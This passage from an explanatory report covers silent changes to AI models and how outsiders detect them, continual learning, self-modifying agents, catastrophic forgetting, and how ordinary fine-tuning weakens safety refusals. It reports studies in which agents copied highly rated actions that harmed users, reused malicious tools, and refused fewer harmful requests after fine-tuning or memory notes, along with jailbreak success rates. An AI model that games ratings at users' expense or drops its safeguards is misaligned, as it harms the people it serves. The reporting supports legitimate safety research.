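| Generated code that ran as delivered and passed its tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| The same code with surrounding text removed | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* objected that the study showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of capability. A model may still be able to do something that it no longer does when given a particular prompt.

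The objection holds for the code. The June version of GPT-4 often put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running as delivered. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's code was better than the March version's.

The mathematics result is less clear. The first version of the study used only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology tried 500 composite numbers and concluded that both GPT-4 models were mostly guessing, with the March model favouring "prime" and the June model favouring "composite". But the table comes from a later version of the study, which used 500 primes and 500 composites. The March model still got 84% right, whereas always giving the same answer would have scored 50%.

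The choice of composites may explain the difference. The critics used only products of two primes above 30, which are hard to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about four-fifths of which are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could probably recognise many of these easy ones without being able to test divisibility in general. The June version almost always answered "composite", usually without writing out its reasoning, even though the prompt asked for it.

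A change in a model's output format can do as much damage as a loss of ability to a business whose software depends on the model. A program that expects bare code fails when the model adds formatting marks, even if the code itself has improved. Average scores can also hide changes in individual answers. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed.

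### How outsiders detect silent changes

The two versions in the 2023 study carried different dates, so customers could tell them apart, which often isn't possible. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API endpoint (the address at which a provider offers a particular model), and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. The endpoint's name ended in "latest", from which customers could learn that the model might change, but not when or how.

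A customer who gets a different answer to the same question can't conclude that the model has changed, because a model's output is usually partly random. Repeating a large set of questions can help, but it soon becomes expensive. Two recent methods use much smaller signals.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a single letter, "x", and ask for one token in reply. Some APIs also return the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens, which contain far more information than the chosen token. These numbers fluctuate slightly even when the weights stay fixed, for example because the provider processes other customers' requests at the same time. The method therefore averages repeated readings from two periods and calculates

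$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|,$$

where n is the number of tokens observed and the two terms are a token's average log probability in each period. To judge whether S is too large to be chance, the software shuffles the readings between the periods many times and counts how often S comes out as large. In tests on small models, this could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA was harder to detect, because it moved the weights much less. Hourly checks of one endpoint would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with 146 and 332 dollars for two older methods.

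Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints from 10 providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or about one per endpoint every 14 months. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37, 34 affected open-weight models, so a customer who chooses such a model because its weights are public can't assume that a hosting platform will keep serving it in the same form. Companies that host open-weight models made up most of the sample, so the results don't show that they make changes more often than other providers. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

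*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without log probabilities, which were returned by only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. The method searches for inputs on which two tokens are tied as the most likely, so that the reply alternates between them even at the setting that should always produce the most likely token. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie. Suppose five such inputs each gave two replies equally often last month. If each input is now sampled three times and gives the same reply every time, the chance of this happening with an unchanged model is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000.

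This method found eight lasting changes across 53 endpoints in 23 days. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights. The other seven are less certain, although similar replacements may explain two of them.

Both methods show only that something changed. The cause could be new weights, less precise storage of the old ones, a different system prompt or new hardware. Providers don't always notice these changes. In 2025, Claude's answers were degraded for weeks before anyone found the faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that were responsible. At their peak, the faults affected 16% of requests to one model.

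Finding out whether a change to a model matters requires testing its behaviour. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compares a model with itself to measure how much two sets of answers differ when nothing has changed. He then fine-tunes models on known proportions of harmful advice and finds that his questions can detect shifts as small as a few percentage points. When the test finds no change, it also gives a limit on how large a change it could have missed.

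Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason in writing before it answers, on medical advice that was partly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a version trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning off, the same fine-tuned versions gave worse answers as the harmful share rose. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, so an updated model may pass its test and then behave differently when the settings change. Kaplan studied only two small models that he had deliberately altered, and it is not yet known whether providers' routine updates produce the same pattern.

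### Continual learning

Continual learning means that a model's weights keep updating as people use it. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the weights of leading chatbots normally stay fixed between updates. When Claude recalls something about a user, the software has looked it up in a separate database. If a model learned immediately from every conversation, malicious users could train it to behave badly, and even well-meant lessons could, in large numbers, cause catastrophic forgetting.

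Cursor's models are the best-documented deployed systems that come close to learning during use. Cursor updates their weights several times a day, but it does so in batches that combine many users' reactions, and it tests each new version before release. Google's Titans, a research design from December 2024, goes further in one respect. It combines a fixed main model with a small memory module that updates its own weights during use, whenever the input is surprising.

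Researchers disagree about whether larger systems need a special method to keep learning after release. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* presents the argument that they don't, then rejects it. According to this argument, models already learn temporarily from their context, the text they can take into account at one time. Some context windows hold one or two million tokens (2 million is about 25 novels). A new employee may need six months to become useful, but a model that could read six months of work at once might not need new weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at Ai2, also expects that larger systems will eventually produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a special method.

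Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, replies that a store of past text can't grow indefinitely as a model gains experience from millions of users. Learning in the weights compresses experience, which helps a model apply it to new cases. Patel also argues that companies waste their best data. He estimates that they use 30% to 50% of their computing power to answer users. He says this work shows which mistakes a model makes in real jobs, but almost none of it improves the model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that the lack of continual learning is a serious obstacle. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said the problem may be easier than it looks.

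Much of this depends on what the model has to learn. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, point out that an assistant may have to remember a user's preference tomorrow, follow a changed policy next week and keep the abilities that someone tested last month. They argue that changing the weights is the wrong way to meet some of these needs. A supplier's returns policy, for example, belongs in a document that the system can look up and someone can correct. That seems right for facts, but it is less convincing for skills that people find hard to write down, such as judging which of a client's requests are urgent. Patel's argument is strongest for those skills.

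A growing memory can change a model's behaviour a great deal, because behaviour depends on context as well as weights. Keeping the weights that the developer tested is therefore less of a safety advantage than it appears.

### Agents that change themselves

An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running code or using websites. Some agents also modify themselves as they work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call this "misevolution" when it leads to harmful results that nobody intended. They looked at changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow (how it divides up and orders its work).

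The memory results are the most striking because the weights didn't change. An agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of software repairs and wrote notes on the strategies it had learned. The researchers then gave it harmful programming requests, with and without those notes. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the notes and 54.4% with them, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The notes came from ordinary repair work, not an attempt to weaken the agent's safeguards. The agent's refusals became less reliable whatever the cause, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the content of the lessons was responsible or whether a long prompt full of coding advice would have had a similar effect.

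In another experiment, Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case contained a history of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, copied actions that had earned good ratings even though doing so harmed the user or the business. A customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested, and a medical agent reassured a person who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. This resembles the GPT-4o failure, except that the misleading ratings were in the model's memory instead of its training. The researchers designed the cases to elicit this behaviour, so the 60% figure doesn't estimate how often it happens in normal use.

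An agent's weights also change when it trains itself. Shao and colleagues tested several models that had learned from tasks they generated themselves, and all of them became less safe. For two models, the team checked safety every 10 steps over 200 steps of training and saw a gradual decline, which a single test at the start would have missed. An agent for operating computers also stopped avoiding phishing websites after the extra training.

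Agents can also acquire faults through their tools. Agents built on leading models created and reused tools with possible security weaknesses in over 76% of cases. When they looked for outside tools and found some containing malicious code, they failed to recognise and reject them nearly 93% of the time. These figures are for 2025 models, and newer models may do better. But a faulty tool can stay in an agent's collection after the developer replaces the model, so a safer model doesn't by itself remove the risk.

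## How later training raises and lowers performance

Most later training aims to make a model better at a particular job, and it often works, as when Cursor trained Kimi K2.5. But it can also damage other abilities the model already had, and occasionally the one the developer wanted to improve.

### Bringing out abilities and adding knowledge

Some gains come from making the model more reliable at things it can already do. The law firm's model has probably seen many contract summaries in pre-training, so a few thousand examples may be enough for it to usually write in the house style. But if the names of the firm's clients never appeared in the pre-training text, the new data must contain every one of them, so the amount of data needed grows with the number of new facts.

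Reinforcement learning relies heavily on existing ability, because it strengthens attempts that succeed. In the group methods that Cursor adapted, the weights don't change if every attempt in a group fails. If a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 57% chance of including a success. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to 0.8%, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

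Robotics provides a recent example of training that brings out an ability. *CSO* (2026) starts from policies (models that turn what a robot sees into movements) that learned by imitating demonstrations. The initial policy succeeded 69.1% of the time on a set of long simulated tasks. Success rose to 96.0% after training that included 200 of the robot's own successful attempts, which took about 538 attempts to collect. AWS's energy-market model, which had to cover a body of specialist knowledge, needed far more examples, though the two cases are too different to compare directly.

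Gains were smaller on a physical robot that had to put a cube into a bowl and then put the bowl on a plate. Reinforcement learning raised an existing policy's overall success rate from 10% to 25%, and the paper's own method reached 30%. These percentages are consistent with 20 attempts per method, in which case the increase from 25% to 30% is one extra success.

### When the updated model is worse

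*ContinualDrive* (2026) tests updates to planners, the models that choose a self-driving car's path. The researchers trained existing planners on one group of driving situations after another, then ran them in closed-loop simulation, where the car's decisions determine what it meets next. Over 12 runs of the planner PlanTF, the final versions scored 0.135 lower than the original on a scale from 0 to 1.

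In the main run, the first update accounted for between 44% and 93% of the drop in performance, depending on the training method, even though it used a type of situation from the original training data. At the same stage, the planner's predicted paths seemed to move closer to the recorded ones. A planner can match recordings better and still drive worse, probably because small errors take the car into positions that the recordings don't cover.

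On average, an update also reversed the outcome in 26% to 29% of scenarios outside the new training data, turning successes into failures or failures into successes. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall success rate fell by only 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Scores from different tests are hard to compare, so Davidson and colleagues used a common scale, compute-equivalent gain, in their 2023 paper *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. It expresses an improvement as the increase in training compute that would have produced the same result. Training compute is the amount of calculation used in training, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

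If P(C) is the score of an ordinary model trained with compute C, and an improved model trained with C₀ scores P′, then

$$\text{CEG}=\frac{C^{*}}{C_0},\qquad\text{where } P(C^{*})=P' .$$

By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the main training run of Olmo 3's larger version took about 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose a model of this size scores 40% on a chemistry test, and each tenfold increase in pre-training compute adds 10 points. If fine-tuning raises the score to 55%, a developer would need 10^1.5, or about 32, times as much compute to match it by pre-training alone. This factor is the compute-equivalent gain. For the PlanTF updates, the gain would be below 1 because their closed-loop scores fell.

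*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) cites the 2023 paper for a much larger figure: specialised data sets can improve performance as much as 1,000 times more pre-training compute would. This comparison covers only the task in question, so the model isn't equal overall to one with 1,000 times the training. The ratio also becomes very large when extra pre-training hardly helps. If each tenfold increase in compute adds only 2 points, a 6-point improvement equals a factor of 1,000. This can easily happen with private data, since public text doesn't contain a company's unpublished results.

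### Gains without new weights

Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that pre-training now accounts for less of the progress in AI. They use "non-model gains" for improvements that don't come from the base model or its standard post-training. These gains come from more computation per answer, the system around the model, or restricted assets such as classified data or special hardware. They can also involve new weights, because the term includes fine-tuning for a narrow use.

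#### More computation per answer

If a model makes ten independent attempts at a problem, each with a 20% chance of being right, there is an 89% chance that at least one is correct. The user benefits only if they can recognise the correct answer. A programmer can run tests, but someone who asks for a legal opinion may have no comparable check.

Goemans and colleagues describe a method called recursive self-aggregation, which let a Qwen model with 4 billion weights perform as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, which is generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

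In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might require only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or samples many answers. That would be a compute-equivalent gain of 100. The second model needs less training but more computation for every question.

#### Tools, programs and memory

Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger. According to Goemans and colleagues, Big Sleep was the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw in software. The tools let the model inspect a program and test for suspected flaws, which it couldn't do from its weights alone.

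*ReSkill* (2026) improves the programs that direct a robot without changing the model's weights. The first programs succeeded in 30.0% of attempts on the development set, and the revised ones averaged 83.6% across ten tasks in the final evaluation. Because the two figures come from different sets, the difference is only a rough measure of the gain. The finished programs run without calling an outside model.

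In *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (2026), the lessons go into a stored memory that the model uses during each task. This avoids training but can become expensive in regular use. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol passed the demonstration stage on 49 of 50 tasks. Afterwards, each attempt used an average of 54.7 model calls and 2.33 million tokens. Learning all the tasks and running 1,000 test episodes cost $1,911, most of it for the tests.

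Changing the software around a model doesn't always improve its performance. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) tested different software set-ups around a coding agent with 31 billion weights. Some set-ups led on the first 30 tasks, but those leads disappeared on 40 new tasks, where one set-up solved 20 and another 19. Across all 70 tasks, six set-ups all solved the same 25 and all failed on the same 20, so the choice between them made no difference on those 45.

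Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that the base model still limits what tools or extra computation can achieve. Big Sleep and many other prominent examples support this objection, since they used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues reply that these methods still let more people reach a given level of ability, even if the best results continue to depend on the best models.

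### Catastrophic forgetting

A model with two weights shows how learning one task can worsen performance on another. Suppose it computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where both weights equal 1. In the old task, both inputs are 1 and the correct answer is 2, which the model gives. In the new task, x₁ is 1, x₂ is 0 and the correct answer is 3.

Training on the new example alone raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on that example. The model now gets the new task right but wrongly answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would solve both tasks, but the loss contains no term for the old example, so training doesn't move the weights towards those values. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes catastrophic forgetting in the same way, as new examples destroying the settings that produced correct answers to old ones.

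A language model has billions of weights and far more ways to fit both tasks, but nothing in ordinary fine-tuning steers it toward them. One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new data. In the small model, training on both examples leads to 3 and −1. *Replay-Driven Continual Learning for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Sen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2023) applies replay to networks of industrial machines, and Amazon's data mixing in Nova Forge follows the same principle.

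How much a model seems to have forgotten depends on when the developer tests it. In an experiment from *Continual Learning via Self-Probe Gradients* (2026), a Qwen model with 600 million weights learned to answer common-sense questions over 25 passes through the data. Its earlier abilities fell sharply at first, then partly recovered. Replay preserved more of them than plain fine-tuning did, both early in training and at the end.

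Earlier training can help a model relearn a fact it has forgotten. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) reports that a model typically needed about four training steps to learn a new fact, and that having been taught a fact before saved about 18% of that work when the model had to learn it again.

### Forgetting and distance from the original model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that would predict how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks in areas such as general knowledge, common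 sense and programming.

At similar scores on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the earlier performance than supervised fine-tuning did. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, most of all after training on mathematics. The reward in reinforcement learning depended only on whether an attempt succeeded, and the training had no explicit penalty for moving away from the original model.

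The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and fine-tuned models, measured on the new task. For a question x, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

where π₀ and π are the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models give to each possible answer y. The result is zero if the two models give identical probabilities. It becomes large if the new model has almost abandoned answers that the old one favoured.

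Suppose a question has two correct answers, A and B, and one wrong answer, C. The table gives invented probabilities for an original model and two fine-tuned versions.

| Model | A (correct) | B (correct) | C (wrong) | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| Trained on examples that always use B | 1% | 98% | 1% | 3.25 |
| Trained to favour any correct answer | 84.9% | 14.1% | 1% | 0.78 |

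The versions trained with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are both right 99% of the time, but the supervised version differs much more from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model towards whichever correct answers are in the data. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own attempts, so it mainly strengthens correct answers that the model was already likely to give.

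Shenfeld and colleagues examined the relationship more closely in a small network that had learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even and to recognise pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network, compared with 71% in the language models. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites the 96% figure when describing the finding, but the 71% figure is more relevant to language models.

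Two further tests suggest that the choice of training answers matters more than the algorithm. For the small network, the team found the fully correct set of labels closest to the original model's predictions. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other test, the team fine-tuned a model on the outputs of a second model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model matched the second model's balance between learning and forgetting.

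Reinforcement learning's advantage may not depend on the fact that it also learns from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a version that doesn't learn from them, and the model still shifted only slightly from the original.

A developer can use this result during training without test data for every old ability. It also suggests that a KL penalty like Cursor's, though calculated only on programming tasks, may protect some abilities outside programming. The protection is incomplete, since 29% of the variation in the language models remains unexplained. None of the six benchmarks tested refusals of harmful requests, and the language-model experiments used only one small model.

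### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Shenfeld and colleagues found that neither the size nor the rank of the weight changes consistently predicted forgetting, and nor did the number of weights that changed. The fact that LoRA trains so few weights is therefore not enough reason to expect it to cause less forgetting than full fine-tuning.

If that finding extends to LoRA, LoRA will protect earlier abilities when it keeps the model's outputs close to the original ones. How close they stay depends on the rank, the data, the size of the training steps and the length of training. A developer who chooses LoRA therefore still needs to test the earlier abilities.

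LoRA makes a bad update easier to reverse. As long as the addition stays separate from the original weights, an operator can remove it and recover the original model exactly. After full fine-tuning, the operator needs a saved copy of the old weights. But full fine-tuning can change a weight matrix in any direction, which may matter when the model has to learn a large body of new knowledge. A low-rank addition may be enough for a house style.

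### Repeated updates

A single round of fine-tuning is often not enough. *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026) describes a language model that turns operators' requests into settings for computing resources. Operators make new kinds of request, and the best response to old ones changes with prices and workloads. Each training example requires a costly search for the right settings, so new data arrive in small batches. Retraining on all past data with each batch would exceed the platform's budget.

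The paper measures how far the model falls short on each batch of tasks. Its measure of forgetting is the average increase in that shortfall since the model's best result on the batch:

$$F=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j<K}\Big(g_{K,j}-\min_{k\ge j} g_{k,j}\Big).$$

K is the number of training stages, and g with subscripts k and j is the shortfall on batch j after stage k. If the shortfall on the first batch was 5 at its lowest and is 12 after the last stage, that batch contributes 7.

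Such a measure starts after the model has trained on the batch, so it can miss damage that the training caused. *ContinualDrive* reports a loss of 0.007 for PlanTF on a similar measure, but a loss of 0.135 when measured against the original model. A customer deciding whether to accept an update needs the comparison with the original model.

Repeated training can work well when a developer still has the old data. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) started with an image classifier for 50 kinds of picture and added five more kinds in each of ten updates. After each update, the model matched the accuracy of one trained from scratch on all the data available by then, and the updates took much less computation in total.

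Factories may not be able to keep all their data because their machines produce too much of it. *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed for the engineering company Bosch, that reconstructs old training examples from the information they leave in the network's weights. The reconstructed examples then join the new ones in the next round of training, as in replay. The method reduced forgetting on public data sets and on Bosch's own machining data.

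A later Bosch study, *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026), covers 25 product configurations introduced over five years. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration while older configurations remained in production. Methods designed to limit forgetting gave better predictions of maintenance needs than alternatives such as plain fine-tuning, and they reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

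The alternatives also included separate models for individual configurations. Training a separate model on a new product can't damage the model for an old one, so the Bosch system's advantage over these models suggests that experience with one configuration helped with others. The Bosch system also used robust optimisation, a way of making decisions that hold up under unfavourable conditions, so better retention may not explain the whole saving.

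Feuerriegel's results are good evidence that a model can be updated for years without losing its earlier usefulness. But the model predicted maintenance from machine data, a much narrower task than a language model's. Bosch can test an updated model on all 25 configurations, whereas the developer of a general language model can't list everything its users rely on.

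## How ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals as well as its other abilities. Since 2023, researchers have found this effect on refusals in many models. It ranges from almost nothing to the loss of nearly all the benefit of safety training, though some of the reported changes are probably measurement errors.

### The 2023 experiment

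Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's hosted service. The training data came from Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of general instructions with helpful answers. Before and after training, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5. The table shows the share of answers that got a 5, the most harmful score.

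| Model | New training data | Before | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Training Llama on Alpaca increased its harmful answers from one to 53. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may have lost what it learned in safety training, or that training it to be helpful may work against training it to be harmless. Nearly every example in datasets like Alpaca rewards the model for answering rather than declining.

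Both models lost more of their safety training on malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than on other subjects, perhaps because the original safety data covered these four less well. Larger steps and smaller batches generally did more damage, so two customers with the same data but different training settings can end up with models that differ in safety.

### Fine-tuned models that people have published

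*NeST* (Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten fine-tuned models that other people had published, and compared each with the model it came from. The fine-tunes were for ordinary purposes such as medical consultation, finance, mathematics, programming and Russian. Each model received 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request with role play or indirect wording. The average attack success rate, meaning the share of prompts that drew an unsafe answer, rose from 44.5% before fine-tuning to 53.8% after. Both figures are high because people write such prompts to get round safety training.

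The rate rose for nine of the ten models. The largest increase, from 25.7% to 58.0%, was in a Chinese-language version of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. Without that model, the average increase would be 6.8 points instead of 9.3. The rate for a finance model rose by only 2.8 points, which could be chance. The Russian model became safer, and its rate fell from 40.5% to 32.1%.

Han and Takahashi found smaller losses in their audit of public fine-tunes. Eight models in the Llama-3.2-1B family scored an average of 4.9 points lower on safety than the official Instruct version. But one of the eight is the pre-trained model from which Meta made the Instruct version, so it never had that safety training. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, mostly because of one model that lost 14.2. The Russian model appears to be in this audit too, and it again scored higher than the Instruct version, by 6.2 points.

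Fine-tuning caused a different problem in four versions of Qwen3-1.7B, which refused too many harmless requests. Their average safety score was slightly higher than the original model's, but their score for answering harmless requests fell by 20.1 points.

### Two medical versions of one Llama model

The widest gap between two similar models comes from a medical study. For *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,100 dangerous medical questions on subjects such as overdoses, covert poisoning and harm to a fetus. About 40% used professional language, as if for a toxicology report. GPT-5-mini judged whether each answer contained unsafe content. It agreed with human reviewers 91% of the time in a check on 200 questions.

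| Model | Starting point | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Pre-training only | 59.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% |
| UltraMedical | The Instruct model | 61.2% |
| Medical-Finetuned | The Instruct model | 4.8% |
| FuseChat, for general conversation | The Instruct model | 4.5% |
| Aloe-Beta, for medicine | Llama-3.1-8B | 23.9% |

On these questions, UltraMedical was about as unsafe as a model with no safety training. 47.5% of its answers contained concrete instructions that could help someone cause harm.

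Medical subject matter can't be the whole explanation, because the other medical fine-tune of the same model reached only 4.8%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the training objective, and say that UltraMedical's makers trained it on medical text without explicit safety constraints. They cite Aloe-Beta as support, because its training data included examples of safe medical answers. But Aloe-Beta started from the pre-trained model, so its fall from 59.7% to 23.9% shows that a model can learn some refusals while it learns medicine, but not that the same examples would have preserved UltraMedical's refusals.

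The models may also differ in the amount of data, the size of the training steps and the style of the answers. Li and colleagues didn't vary these one at a time, so the cause of the 56-point gap is unknown. They also let most models write up to 512 tokens but limited fine-tunes trained on short answers to 128, and a shorter answer has less room for harmful detail. A proper test would be to train the Instruct model several times on one medical data set, changing a single factor each time.

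### Why harmless data can weaken refusals

Researchers have proposed three mechanisms, which could all operate at once. Each has some experimental support.

#### The first words of an answer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The probability of a whole answer y to a request x is therefore a product:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

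*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) presents evidence that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer. Those tokens matter because an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal, and one that opens with "Sure" usually continues with help. Further into the answer, the model behaves much as it did before safety training.

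*Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) gives three reasons why safety training mostly changes the opening of a reply. People normally refuse at the start, so the training examples do too. Penalties that keep the model close to its earlier version discourage larger changes. Finally, because the opening determines so much of what follows, changing it is the easiest way to produce a refusal.

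A simple calculation shows why this makes refusals fragile. Let q be the probability that the model opens with a refusal, and h the probability that any other opening leads to a harmful answer. If refusals stay refusals, the share of harmful answers is

$$(1-q)\,h .$$

Suppose a model opens with a refusal for 98% of harmful requests and gives harmful answers to 80% of the rest. Then 1.6% of its answers to these requests are harmful. If fine-tuning lowers the refusal rate to 70%, the share rises to 24%, even though the model has learned no new harmful information. Datasets like Alpaca could have this effect because their answers go straight to the point, which makes direct openings more likely for every kind of request.

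The 2024 paper tested the idea by limiting how much fine-tuning could change the probabilities of the opening tokens. This reduced the damage from fine-tuning attacks, which is good evidence that the opening matters. Safety training doesn't have to be shallow. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that assesses a request before committing to a decision, and the effect of its safety training is spread over that assessment. When the researchers overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe to match.

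#### Shared directions in the weights

Learning a task may require changes to weights that refusals also depend on. If L_task is the loss on the new data and L_safe the loss on examples of correct refusals, one small training step changes the second loss by approximately

$$L_{\text{safe}}(\theta-\eta\nabla L_{\text{task}})-L_{\text{safe}}(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{task}} .$$

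The dot product on the right measures whether the two gradients point the same way. If they are at right angles, the step doesn't change refusals. For example, if the task gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.5, 1), the dot product is −0.5, and a step of size 0.1 raises the safety loss by 0.05.

SafeLoRA, a method from 2024, tries to identify the directions that matter for safety. It subtracts the weights of a model without safety training from those of the version with it:

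$$V=W_{\text{aligned}}-W_{\text{unaligned}} .$$

After a LoRA fine-tune, the software compares the update with its projection onto the directions in V, and uses the projection instead if the two differ too much. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues found that this usually made Llama models less harmful, but it made one Qwen model trained on science questions less safe and less accurate (*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, 2026). V represents safety only roughly, because it also contains everything else the model learned in post-training, such as following instructions.

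Behrouzi and colleagues identified neurons whose activity distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts. Retraining only these neurons in the ten published fine-tunes restored refusals almost completely, so a small part of the network is enough to control refusals. The result doesn't show that fine-tuning had damaged these neurons, because retraining a few influential neurons could also make up for damage elsewhere.

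Han and Takahashi took a more direct approach by comparing the direction of a model's internal refusal signal before and after fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 means no change. Values in the Llama-3.2-1B family ranged from 0.18 to 1.00 but were only weakly related to how much worse a model became. Some models with almost no change in direction still deteriorated considerably. The measure of deterioration combined safety with cyber misuse, excessive refusal and general ability, so this is a weak test of whether the direction predicts lost refusals.

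#### Similarity between the safety data and the new data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, propose that refusals are most fragile when a model learned them from examples that resemble the new task. To test this they built their own safety-trained models, because companies rarely publish their safety data. They started with pre-trained Llama-2 models, taught them to follow instructions, and added 5,000 examples of safe responses to harmful prompts. The examples were the ones most similar to the later task, the ones least similar, or a random selection. The team then fine-tuned each model on Alpaca or on a set of chat summaries and measured the share of harmful answers:

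| Model and later task | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7 billion weights, summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13 billion weights, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13 billion weights, summaries | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

In every row, the model trained on the least similar safety data was the safest, by up to 10.3 points. The effect of similarity is probably smaller than that, because the larger models trained on similar data were already less safe before any fine-tuning. They gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time on average, compared with 10.3% for those trained on dissimilar data. The amount of safety data mattered more. When the team used all 7,700 or so examples, including the similar ones, the figure in the last row fell to 53.3%.

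#### Training on a model's own answers

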